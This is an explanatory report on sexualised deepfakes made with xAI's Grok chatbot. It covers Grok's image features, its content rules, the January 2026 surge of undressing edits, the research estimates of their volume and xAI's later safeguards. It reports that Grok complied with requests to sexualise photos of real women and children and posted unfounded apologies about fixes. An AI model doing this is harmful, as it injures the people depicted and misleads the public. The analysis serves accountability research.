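# Sexualised deepfakes on Grok after xAI's January 2026 pledge

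## Grok, its image generator and its rules on sexual content

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also makes and edits images and video. In January 2026 xAI promised to stop it from producing sexualised images of real people, after users had made millions of them. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 12 June 2026) reported that the magazine WIRED had checked hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of such images and videos. Two weeks later the technology publication The Information reported that two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats and other sexual uses (quoted by the blogger Gruber, 2026).

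### The terms

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that someone has made or altered with AI and that depicts a real, identifiable person. Some definitions are wider. The one in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) also covers fictional people and things. That document gives the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's findings from an investigation into Grok under the country's private-sector privacy law. A deepfake need not be sexual; it could be a fake clip of a finance minister announcing a tax.

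Non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII, means nude or sexual images of a person that somebody makes or shares without that person's consent, whether the images are photographs or computer-generated. It includes a private photo that a former partner leaks, which is not a deepfake, as well as a sexual deepfake of an actress who never agreed to it. Nudification means altering a photo of a clothed person so that they appear undressed or nearly so. The result is a deepfake, and it is also NCII unless the person consented. Many sexual deepfakes don't involve nudification, because a user can also have a generator create a famous woman's likeness from a written description alone.

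Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means sexual images of minors. It is illegal regardless of consent, and many laws also cover generated images. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that assesses media and technology for families, wrote in January that people had been using Grok's account on the social network X to make sexual deepfakes since the summer of 2025, and that some of the images were CSAM.

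NSFW ("not safe for work") is by far the broadest of these labels. It covers sexual content of any kind, including lawful pictures of adults who do not exist. The estimate in The Information is for NSFW activity, so it does not show how much of Grok's traffic involves real people.

Sexualised deepfakes predate Grok. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article on the January backlash, dates the first app for undressing women in photos to around 2019. *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (404 Media, 2026) describes the events on X as an escalation of a problem long familiar across the internet. Older nudification apps gave the image to the person who requested it, but Grok could post it publicly on X. Fortune (2026) cited that visibility as one reason the problem grew.

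### Who owns Grok, and who can see its images

xAI released Grok in November 2023, when X, the former Twitter, belonged to a different Musk company. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the holding companies of xAI and of X Corp., which runs X, became sister subsidiaries of X.AI Holdings Corp. on 28 March 2025. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the direct parent of X.AI Holdings.

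In July, Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that the company had changed its name. In October, Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that Musk said the unit would become SpaceXSI because President Trump wanted the term "Super Intelligence". Grok's users now contract with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). xAI is still the least confusing name for the company, which was called that when it made its promise in January and when WIRED published in June.

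xAI and X Corp. are still separate companies within the group, and they run different entrances to Grok. xAI operates the @Grok account, which in most respects works like any other account on X. A user mentions it in a thread and asks for a picture, and the account replies in the same thread. If the thread is public, so is the picture, from the first second. The woman in it may see it there, and so may her colleagues.

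Grok on X is a chat function inside X, which X Corp. provides to people with an X account. Standalone Grok consists of the Grok app and the website Grok.com, both run by xAI, and has settings that the other two ways of using Grok lack. In both Grok on X and standalone Grok, other people can open a picture only if the user who made it shares its unique link.

An image available only by link is not very private, because anyone who has the link can post it on X or in a forum, making the image about as public as a reply from the @Grok account. The material WIRED found on Grok.com had spread this way, and International Business Times UK reported that some of the links had appeared on X only days earlier. Until somebody shares the link, no outsider can see the image, count it or complain about it, and the person it depicts may never learn that it exists. Figures that researchers compile from public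 posts therefore cover only one of the three ways to use Grok's image generator. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked xAI for a breakdown of harmful deepfakes, the company answered that it had no reliable method of producing one for Standalone Grok.

xAI had not thought the difference between the entrances important. It assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general and left out the @Grok account, on the ground that the account merely gave users "an alternative means of access" to services that already existed. The Commissioner disagreed, since whatever the account generates goes to everyone who can see the thread. The Commissioner has the better of this argument. The computation may be identical, but a sexualised picture on one man's phone and the same picture under a woman's own holiday post do very different damage.

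### From a borrowed model to the "Edit Image" button

Grok could not make pictures at all in its first nine months. The Commissioner's findings give the sequence after that:

| Date | Change | Where |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Image generation, with another company's model | Grok on X |
| December 2024 | Aurora, xAI's own model | Grok on X and Standalone Grok |
| March 2025 | Image generation on request in threads | @Grok account |
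| About April 2025 | Editing of existing images on request | @Grok account |
| July 2025 | Grok Imagine in place of Aurora | All three |
| 23–24 December 2025 | "Edit Image" button on pictures in X | Button on X, editing on Grok.com |

The borrowed model was Flux, from Black Forest Labs. Fortune (2024) wrote that the hands-off approach seemed central to the product's appeal, and that X users were having fun with sexualised caricatures of politicians. Grok therefore had a reputation for being permissive before xAI had its own image models.

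When Grok gained image editing in about April 2025, anyone with a picture on X became a possible victim. A generator that works from text can in practice depict a real person only if its training data contained many pictures of her, which is true of film stars and few other people. With an editing tool, the user supplies the face by uploading a photo.

Grok Imagine then made the edits more convincing. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada singles out one improvement over Aurora, which is that the face in the edited image stayed closer to the original. An editing model generates a new picture guided by the old one, and the features can drift in the process. If they drift far enough, the result looks like a different woman, and friends or employers are less likely to take it for the victim. Most of the harms that the Commissioner lists, including damage to reputation, loss of work and sextortion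 (blackmail with sexual images), depend on somebody recognising the victim, and better preservation of the face makes recognition nearly certain. Users making ordinary edits, such as changing the background of their own passport photo, also want the face preserved, so xAI could hardly have left this improvement out.

Finally, the "Edit Image" button removed most of the remaining effort of altering an image. It appeared on images throughout X, including other people's. Clicking it took users to Grok.com, where they could alter the image and then download it or post it back to X.

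The button probably drew attention to an ability that Grok already had, and other users then copied what they saw in their feeds. The Commissioner comes close to blaming the button itself for everything that followed within the week, and the timing fits. But an image made through the button stayed private until the user posted it, whereas the complaints, by the Commissioner's own account, mainly concerned the @Grok account, which had already been able to edit photos in public for eight months. Common Sense Media also dates the abuse to well before the button.

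### What the rules allow

Grok Imagine launched with four video modes, Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy, according to Tom's Guide in *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*. Spicy produced sexualised content and partial nudity, though the tool blurred the most explicit results and marked them "moderated". Most chatbots restrict adult material, as Semafor noted in *AI chatbot Grok under fire for sexual images* (2026), and Musk has marketed Grok as the edgier choice. Former employees told The Washington Post, for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, that xAI had loosened its limits on sexual material as part of a push for popularity and had ignored internal warnings about the risks.

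Grok Imagine's rules on depicting real people were unclear from the start. PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) found that it generally allowed depictions of celebrities, with some further restrictions that nobody outside the company could identify precisely. For instance, it would not make a picture of a pregnant Donald Trump. Two days later, Ticong's *From Taylor to Scarlett* (2025) described reports that Spicy mode could produce non-consensual deepfake clips of famous women.

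On 14 August 2025 a coalition of consumer and privacy groups sent the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) to American prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission. The request described the new mode as an aid to NCII. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, published a warning titled *Grok's "Spicy" AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. xAI therefore had written warning more than four months before the flood of images on X.

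After that flood, SpaceX still named "'Spicy' Imagine Mode" among its products in the papers for its stock market flotation in May 2026, which PC Gamer quotes. Gizmodo reported the accompanying warning to investors, which mentions "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

Musk gave the plainest account of what Grok is meant to permit on 14 January 2026, when he wrote that, with NSFW settings switched on, it should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", according to a BBC report carried by the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026). He based this on what R-rated films can show, which Americans under 17 may watch in a cinema only with an adult. He called the R rating the de facto standard in America and said that the limits would vary by country. On the same day, xAI announced that it had acted to stop the Grok account from editing photos of real people into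 "revealing clothing such as bikinis", as Bloomberg reported in *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Together, the two statements make the limit depend on whether the person is real as well as on how much of the body is shown.

Under xAI's terms of service, Grok may respond with "sexual situations". This phrase is weak evidence that xAI takes a permissive approach, although press reports have made much of it and International Business Times UK interpreted it that way. It was already in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), dated 2 January, half a year before Grok Imagine existed. In xAI's *Terms of Service* of April 2026 and the current ones, the phrase refers to "dialogue" and appears in a passage on the minimum age, which is 13, as a caution to parents, and it does not give anyone permission to make sexual pictures.

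More importantly, the current terms make users responsible for their inputs and outputs. If the material includes someone's likeness, users warrant that they have the necessary consents, but no one checks. Both companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they have no process for obtaining consent from the people depicted, and argued that this is the user's duty. These terms don't apply to Grok on X, where X's own terms apply instead.

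The prohibitions are in a separate document, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). It barred users from depicting "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and from sexualising children. It also had a general ban on violating privacy, but it did not mention undressing anyone, which left a gap for the kind of image that caused the trouble. Few people would call a picture of a woman in a bikini pornographic, so a user who had edited a stranger's photo to show her in one could say that he had kept to the specific rule on sexual likenesses.

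SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August, forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other alteration that puts a real person in "an intimate or sexual context". A service that archives companies' terms had already captured the clause on 12 July, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), and ConductAtlas' *User Agreement to AUP Compliance* (2026) dates the previous version to 11 May. xAI therefore probably had the ban in writing by May, though an earlier version may have contained it too.

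### Why this line is hard to enforce

A company that bans all sexual images only has to detect whether each image is sexual. Under Grok's rules, it must also detect whether the person shown is real, and a mistake on either question lets a forbidden image through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter recognises 95 of every 100 sexual images. Under a blanket ban, five get past. If the filter must also recognise that the person is real, and does so nine times in ten, about 14 or 15 of every 100 sexual images of real people get past, nearly three times as many. This assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, which they may not be. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, made the general point to Business Insider (2025) months before the January scandal that a company that draws no hard line gets "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

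Both questions are also harder than they look. A program cannot reliably tell from a realistic picture alone whether its subject is a real person. And whether an image is sexual can depend on where it came from. A photo of a woman in a bikini on a beach is unremarkable, but if she was wearing a suit in the original, the edited image is nudification. To distinguish the two, a classifier (a program that sorts images or requests into categories such as allowed and prohibited) needs the original image or the user's request as well as the finished picture.

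Blanket bans can also fail. Google bars its systems from producing explicit material, yet its Gemini produced one of the images that WIRED asked for. Still, a firm with a blanket ban can set its filters to refuse whenever in doubt without blocking anything it meant to sell. xAI, by contrast, has customers who want adult content, and International Business Times UK mentions their complaints about tighter moderation since January.

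The first case is a request for a topless image of a woman the user has invented. Musk's standard allows this, so the system should comply, but it must also check that the description does not match a known person and that the figure looks adult. Because an invented woman has no date of birth, her age can only be judged from her appearance, and a mistake produces CSAM under the many laws that cover generated images. The risk is real, since some xAI workers told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated CSAM in their work.

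The ban on sexual likenesses covers celebrities, and the system can look for them by comparing names in the request, and faces in the result, with those of well-known people. It cannot sensibly refuse every request about a celebrity, since Grok's users may make ordinary pictures of public figures and much political satire depends on their doing so. It therefore has to judge which images are sexual. Some of the material that WIRED found was photorealistic and some was animated or plainly synthetic. In some of it the women were partly clothed, and the scenario made the image sexual. The ban applies to a sexual cartoon of a recognisable actress as much as to a fake photograph. A filter tuned to nudity in realistic pictures would miss a good part of this material.

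A private person's photo is the hardest of the three cases. The answer is again no, but the system has no list of private people to check her face against. It receives a picture of a clothed woman and an instruction, and it cannot tell whether she is the user, the user's wife, a girl from the user's school or not a real person at all. PetaPixel's report on the launch of Grok Imagine reproduces a post by a user who had applied Spicy mode to what she called an "AI model", a lawful use that the system cannot distinguish from the abuse of a stranger. Checking for consent does not solve the problem either. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that verifying consent might be impractical on a service like this, but held that xAI and X Corp. had created that difficulty themselves.

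The remaining option is to refuse every request to undress the person in an uploaded photo, even though this will annoy some users whose models are invented. xAI has moved in that direction. Before the findings came out in June, it told the Commissioner that it had become better at identifying and rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing.

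## The January 2026 flood of images and how it was counted

### How the practice spread

In late December 2025, users of X increasingly asked the @Grok account to undress people in photographs. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for such requests and found that the first recent one Grok fulfilled was from 17 December. The number of requests rose on 27 December, a few days after the "Edit Image" button appeared, and had reached the hundreds by 30 December. *Live Coverage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), a timeline for the news site Futurism, cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day, which found that Grok was already fulfilling such requests for a growing number of users on 20–22 December.

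On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls in sexualised clothing and estimated their ages at 12 to 16. X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they began investigating the same day.

Three days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), traces the surge in interest to that day. The @Grok account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. Requests were already rising, so Musk's post was probably not the only cause, but nothing else that week showed the idea to so many people at once.

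Most users asked Grok to put a woman in a bikini, underwear or transparent clothing, and some also wanted sexual poses. *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (Reuters, 2026) counted 102 public requests for Grok to edit a photo to put someone in a bikini during ten minutes around midday US Eastern Time on 2 January. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more. Most of the targets were young women, and in most cases Reuters couldn't immediately establish their identity or age. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so anyone who collects posts days later will miss some of the activity.

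Few of the people depicted were famous. The European non-profit AI Forensics took the first large sample of Grok's pictures, and its report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), found a recognisable public figure in only 6% of them. The public figures who appeared most often were men such as Donald Trump, Musk and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Actresses and singers also appeared in sexualised images, but the January flood mainly affected people with no fame or a modest online following. In that respect it differed from the material that WIRED found on Grok.com in June.

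Men were also targets. For its report *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, collected about 1,600 abusive requests made in one hour on 7 January. Of these, 1,168 were about women and 457 were about men. Sexual requests made up 98% of those about women and 66% of those about men. Many of the requests about men aimed to ridicule them, for instance by making them look fat or infantile. CIR searched by keyword, so its sample can't be used to estimate how common such requests were among all requests to Grok.

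More than half of the requests CIR collected used similar or repeated wording, which suggests that users copied one another. Copying was easy because a public thread shows both the request and the picture it produced. According to Bouchaud, 95% of @Grok mentions were replies to other posts, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the post's author. Users could also find examples in the photos tab of Grok's X page, which displayed all of its public pictures, according to the Irish Examiner's *Global outrage over Grok AI images on X*.

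Objecting to the images could prompt requests for more. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a New Year's Eve photo of herself in a red dress with her cat, and strangers had Grok produce nearly naked versions of it. When she objected on X, others asked Grok for more explicit ones, Reuters reported.

X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocuous-looking words. Some no doubt did, but AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief based on the same sample, notes that this was unnecessary because simple and direct requests worked. The requests that Reuters saw Grok fulfil were also simple and direct. By mid-January several governments had opened investigations, and xAI had restricted image generation on X in two steps, on 8 and 14 January.

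### The counts

Bouchaud's sample consists of 20,000 images that the @Grok account posted between 25 December and 1 January, at the request of about 8,500 users. Bouchaud collected them on 2 January without filtering for content, and made no claims about images outside the sample. Bouchaud then used Google's Gemini model to classify each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent gender and age, and whether the person was in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. Gemini classified 53% of the images as showing minimal attire, and 81% of those showed women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions, but only roughly, since results from a sample that small can be off by about ten percentage points either way by chance.

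The hourly figure comes from Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, analysed 24 hours of @Grok's posts on 5 and 6 January and identified about 6,700 images an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying. The full article, carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), adds that Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, but does not explain how Oh classified them. The other five leading websites for such material averaged 79 new images an hour, so Grok's rate was about 85 times theirs. The comparison presumably covers only images displayed on those sites, which would exclude any that a nudification app sends straight to the customer.

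The estimate of three million sexualized images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center is a campaign group that studies online abuse. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January as the last day, but that would make the period 12 days.

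The Center used a broad definition, quoted by Engadget, that counts a photorealistic image as sexualised if it shows a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, a person in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", or sexual fluids. Of the 20,000 images, 12,995 (65%) met this definition, according to the results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center applied that share to all 4.6 million images and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised. It used the same method to estimate that 23,338 sexualised images appeared to show children, based on 101 in the sample.

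Three million sexualised images in eleven days is about 190 a minute. Images of children made up 0.8% of the sexualised total, or one every 41 seconds. Each picture in the sample represents about 231 on X. If the sample was truly random, the estimate of three million has a margin of error of only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is much less certain because it is based on 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

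Misclassification is a larger concern than sampling error. Engadget reported that the Center used an AI tool to identify what share of the images were sexualised, and advised some caution for that reason. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a spokesperson for the Center who called the sample "manually reviewed". Both accounts may be true if staff checked the tool's results, but neither gives an error rate.

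Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. They took the number of posts from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X, and examined 525,000 of the images from 1 to 7 January. They used one AI model to identify images containing women and another to identify sexual images, and the reporters reviewed a selection by hand. They found that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women. Applying that share to 4.4 million images gives 1.8 million, which they call a conservative estimate. The estimate assumes that the two days at either end of the period, which they did not sample, resembled the seven they did.

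### Why the totals differ

| Count | Period | What it counts | Share of Grok's images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | No total |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% | 6,700 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 11,400 |
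| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 8,300 |

Nearly all of the gap between the Center's three million and the Times's 1.8 million comes from the share of images that each classed as sexualised. The Center started from 4.6 million images in 11 days and the Times from 4.4 million in nine. That difference of about 200,000 is roughly what one would expect for the Center's two extra days, 29 and 30 December, when use was already climbing.

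Part of that gap arises because the Times figure leaves out men. If 81% of the Center's sexualised images showed women, as in Bouchaud's sample, then about 53% of all Grok's images would be sexualised pictures of women, compared with 41% in the Times. On this rough estimate, leaving out men accounts for about half of the 24-point gap, and the Times's stricter definition of sexual images accounts for the other half. The article by Conger and colleagues links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which presumably did the sorting. Such a tool may well not flag an ordinary picture of a woman in a swimsuit, which the Center's definition automatically includes.

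Oh's figure of 6,700 sexualised images an hour is the lowest of the three rates, even though Oh's estimate of their share of Grok's output, 85%, is the highest. Together, the two figures imply that the account was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total, whereas the Times's data average more than 20,000. Perhaps 5 and 6 January were quiet days, but that is hard to reconcile with a 6 January post in which Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the highest engagement in the company's history. More likely, Oh's collection caught fewer than half of the images. In that case, 6,700 is too low as a count of all sexualised images, and 85% might be too high if the missing images were mostly harmless.

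Bouchaud's 53% figure comes mostly from days before the surge in images. It is also based only on clothing, so it excludes images of clothed people in sexual poses.

### How much of it was NCII

None of the January counts measured non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The Center did not look at what users had asked for, as Engadget pointed out, so its count of three million images includes pictures of people Grok invented from a written description, pictures that users requested of themselves, and holiday photos of people in swimwear in which the user changed only the sky.

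The Center's estimate of three million "sexualized images" was soon repeated with a narrower meaning. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, described all three million as "non-consensual".

Still, most of the images were probably non-consensual. The requests typically came from strangers replying to other people's posts, as the women who spoke to reporters described. Replies under someone else's post made up 97.5% of all uses of @Grok, but this is only weak evidence because it includes other requests, such as fact checks.

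A later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), applied a stricter count to 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had made an image. It counted a conversation only if a user explicitly requested intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations (5.3%), and a human annotator read all of those and kept 1,526 (3.05%). In 57 of the 1,526, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, which may mean that they consented. Without those, the share is 2.94%.

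The 65% and 3% figures are not directly comparable, because the definition had changed and xAI's January restrictions were in force by then. The study is more useful for showing how much each step changed the count. Human review removed 42% of what the model had flagged, and possible consent ruled out less than 4% of the remainder. The models used in January probably made fewer mistakes, since it is easier to recognise a bikini than to tell whether a person is real. When three people independently labelled 200 of the conversations, their disagreements included whether the person was real and whether the result was intimate.

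No one has measured what share of the Times's 1.8 million images show fictional or consenting women. If it were, say, a third, that would still leave 1.2 million images from one account in nine days.

The figures for children also need careful reading. Bouchaud's 2%, or about 400 images, covers every image in which somebody looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing, as AI Forensics later clarified in a note. Bouchaud checked this subset by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images, compared with the Center's estimate of 23,000. The two estimates cover different periods and use different definitions, and both depend on guessing age from a face. Neither establishes how many of the images are legally CSAM, and Bouchaud expressly declined to give a legal assessment. There is no doubt that such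 images exist, however, and some of those that Bouchaud examined showed children who looked younger than five.

The counts also cover only the @Grok account, so they leave out a great deal. San Antonio Express-News' *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported Musk's boast that Grok's text-to-image feature had produced 5.5 billion images in 30 days. If that is right and output was steady, the Center's 4.6 million amount to roughly one in 440 of the images produced over the 11 days. AI Forensics separately analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It does not describe the conversations as a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common such content is on Grok.

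There is no count of victims either. One woman may appear in a single image or in hundreds, because users ask for one version after another.

### What the companies answered

X and xAI did not dispute the estimates with figures of their own. Neither responded to the Times, X did not respond to Bloomberg, and xAI did not respond when the San Antonio Express-News asked about the Center's estimate. Before any of the large counts appeared, xAI answered a Reuters inquiry about sexualised images of children with "Legacy Media Lies". Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok, which does not contradict the Center or AI Forensics, because their counts include children in swimwear.

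Gilmour (2026) covered the research for the Scottish magazine Holyrood in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*. Gilmour could quote only a general statement from the week before, in which X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada had the power to formally ask how many images there were, but obtained only one figure. X Corp. had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII by 6 March after reports from users in Canada. That figure depends on users noticing and reporting images, so it is a poor guide to the total. The Commissioner listed the outside estimates but took no position on the precise volume, concluding only that the images were present on the platforms. The public data indicated this, and neither company had denied it.

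## What xAI promised and which safeguards it added

Grok generated some of the first apologies for the January images. One of its posts said "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", as The Express Tribune reported. Grok generates such posts in response to users' prompts, without information about what xAI's engineers are doing, so they don't commit the company to anything. The companies' own commitments began on 3 January, with posts from Musk and from X's Safety account.

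### Early January: penalties, then a paywall

On 3 January, Musk threatened that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*. X Safety repeated the threat that day and added that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police "as necessary". Ars Technica's headline was *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*.

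The threat named no country and seemed to apply to anyone using Grok, but it covered only illegal content, and laws differ from place to place. In Britain, sharing non-consensual intimate images was already a crime, according to the communications regulator Ofcom (2026), and lawmakers were still working on further bans. If a stranger had altered a woman's photo to show her in a bikini, she could not tell from the statement whether X considered the picture illegal. X also did not say that Grok would stop making such pictures.

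The next change, which most reports date to 9 January, limited image generation and editing through the @Grok account to paying subscribers but did not restrict what they could ask for. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*, a spokesperson for the British prime minister's office said that X had merely turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service".

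### The announcement of 14 January

The statement people usually mean by xAI's January pledge also came from X Safety. X said it had introduced technical barriers so that users could no longer have the Grok account edit pictures of "real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The measures also applied to paying subscribers. Harrison Dupré quotes the post as covering the account "on X globally", but DW and The Washington Times (2026) quote it without those words, so X may have edited the post. Neither wording exempts any country.

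X also announced a geoblock, which disables a function based on where the user appears to be. It applied to generating images of real people in swimwear, underwear or similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The geoblock covered the @Grok account and Grok on X.

The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* reported that it was unclear which ability X had removed everywhere and which it had only geoblocked. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* probably offers the best reading, which distinguishes editing an existing photo from generating a picture from text. On that reading, the announcement promised the following.

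| Access point | Editing a photo of a real person | Generating a real person from text |
|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | Block in all countries | Block only where illegal |
| Grok on X | No worldwide block | Block only where illegal |
| Standalone Grok | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Bloomberg's headline, that xAI was blocking Grok from making sexualised images of real people, therefore overstated what X had promised. Under X's wording, a user in a country without a relevant law could still ask the @Grok account to generate an image of a film star in a bikini. Ofcom described the change more carefully, welcoming measures concerning "the Grok account". It continued its investigation, and had already asked xAI separately what the company was doing to protect people in Britain.

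Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that on 15 January the Associated Press could still edit images with Grok without paying, through the "Edit image" button on X and through the standalone website and app.

The geoblock fits the way national regulators work. Two days earlier, Ofcom had said that platforms could protect people in Britain without changing what users elsewhere could see. Geoblocking works better against viewing images than against making them, because the block depends on the creator's location while most of the harm occurs where the person depicted is. A man in a country without a ban can create a picture of a woman in London and post it on X, where her colleagues can see it.

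In the rest of the announcement, which concerned enforcement, X said that it removed "high-priority violative content", including CSAM and non-consensual nudity, according to MobileSyrup's *X says it will finally stop letting Grok create undressed images*. X also said that it reported accounts seeking child sexual exploitation material to the police "as necessary", but The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company finally blocks nude image generation* pointed out that it did not explain when that would be.

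X gave the people pictured no new controls. According to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*, a coalition of American attorneys general demanded later in January that users be able to stop the @Grok account from replying to their posts or editing their images at someone else's request.

### April: a prohibition

In April, after NBC reported on similar images, X Safety said it prohibited non-consensual explicit deepfakes and the use of "our tools to undress real people". The part of the statement quoted by International Business Times UK does not limit the ban to particular countries or access points. "Our tools" could include Standalone Grok, although xAI runs that service and the statement came from X.

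X's April statement that it prohibited undressing seems broader than the January announcement, but it is a different kind of promise. It could be true even while users went on breaking the rule. A test that produces a forbidden picture shows that the rule did not stop that user, but the same test on the @Grok account would directly contradict the January claim to have measures that prevent such edits.

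The April rule against explicit deepfakes also depends on consent, which neither company checks. The January block on editing covered real people in revealing clothing whether or not they had consented. A filter can apply such a rule without knowing the user's relationship to the person in the photo.

The companies' lawyers went further than either public statement. In a letter of 6 March to Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse and was suing the companies, they wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted the generation of NCII or CSAM. The letter named the chatbot at Grok.com and both ways of using Grok on X. In the same case, the companies argued that nobody could technically guarantee complete compliance. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) found that this argument did not fit with their claim that making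 CSAM with Grok was now impossible.

By November, the wording was more cautious. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, the company said Grok Imagine's protections "are designed to refuse any request" for explicit images of minors or real people. This describes what the protections are meant to do and doesn't guarantee that they work. "Explicit" is also narrower than January's "revealing clothing such as bikinis", and many of the deepfakes had been bikini pictures.

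### When the changes took effect

The fullest chronology is the one the companies gave the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The table below adds one item from the Dutch case, the filters of 4 January.

| Date | What the companies say they did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December | Started a crisis protocol and "sweeps" for prohibited content | X |
| About 4 January | Strengthened filters against sexualised images of children | Grok on X and Grok.com |
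| 8 January | Blocked requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people | @Grok account |
| 8 January | Limited image generation to X Premium subscribers | @Grok account |
| 14 January | Extended the block on deepfakes to all users | Grok on X and Standalone Grok |
| 16 and 22 January | Issued stricter internal guidelines | X Corp. |
| By June | Closed the Imagine tab to non-paying users and limited how much they could generate in the Chat tab | Standalone Grok |
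| By June | Improved detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing | xAI's systems |
| By June | Began further searches for violations | Social media sites |

The companies introduced their first technical measures against sexualised images of adults 11 days after they say they noticed the problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million images covers almost exactly those 11 days. Neither company switched off the @Grok account's image tools for everyone, although doing so would have immediately ended the public part of the abuse.

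The block of 8 January is hard to reconcile with contemporary reports, which describe only the new paywall. According to Harrison Dupré's timeline, paying users were still undressing people on 9 January. However, Bouchaud's organisation, AI Forensics, found in its updated report that the share of the account's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from over half to below 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall reduces the number of images, but there is no obvious reason why it alone should lower that share so much. xAI probably introduced some filter before the announcement, though an incomplete one.

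The date for Standalone Grok is more doubtful. xAI told the Commissioner that the block reached Standalone Grok on 14 January, but X's announcement that day did not mention it, and several news organisations still obtained sexual images of real people from it on 15 January. The lawyers' letter in the Dutch case says that safeguards for real people had applied worldwide "as of at least 20 January". xAI may have started on the 14th and finished by the 20th, in which case the date it gave the Commissioner was the start date.

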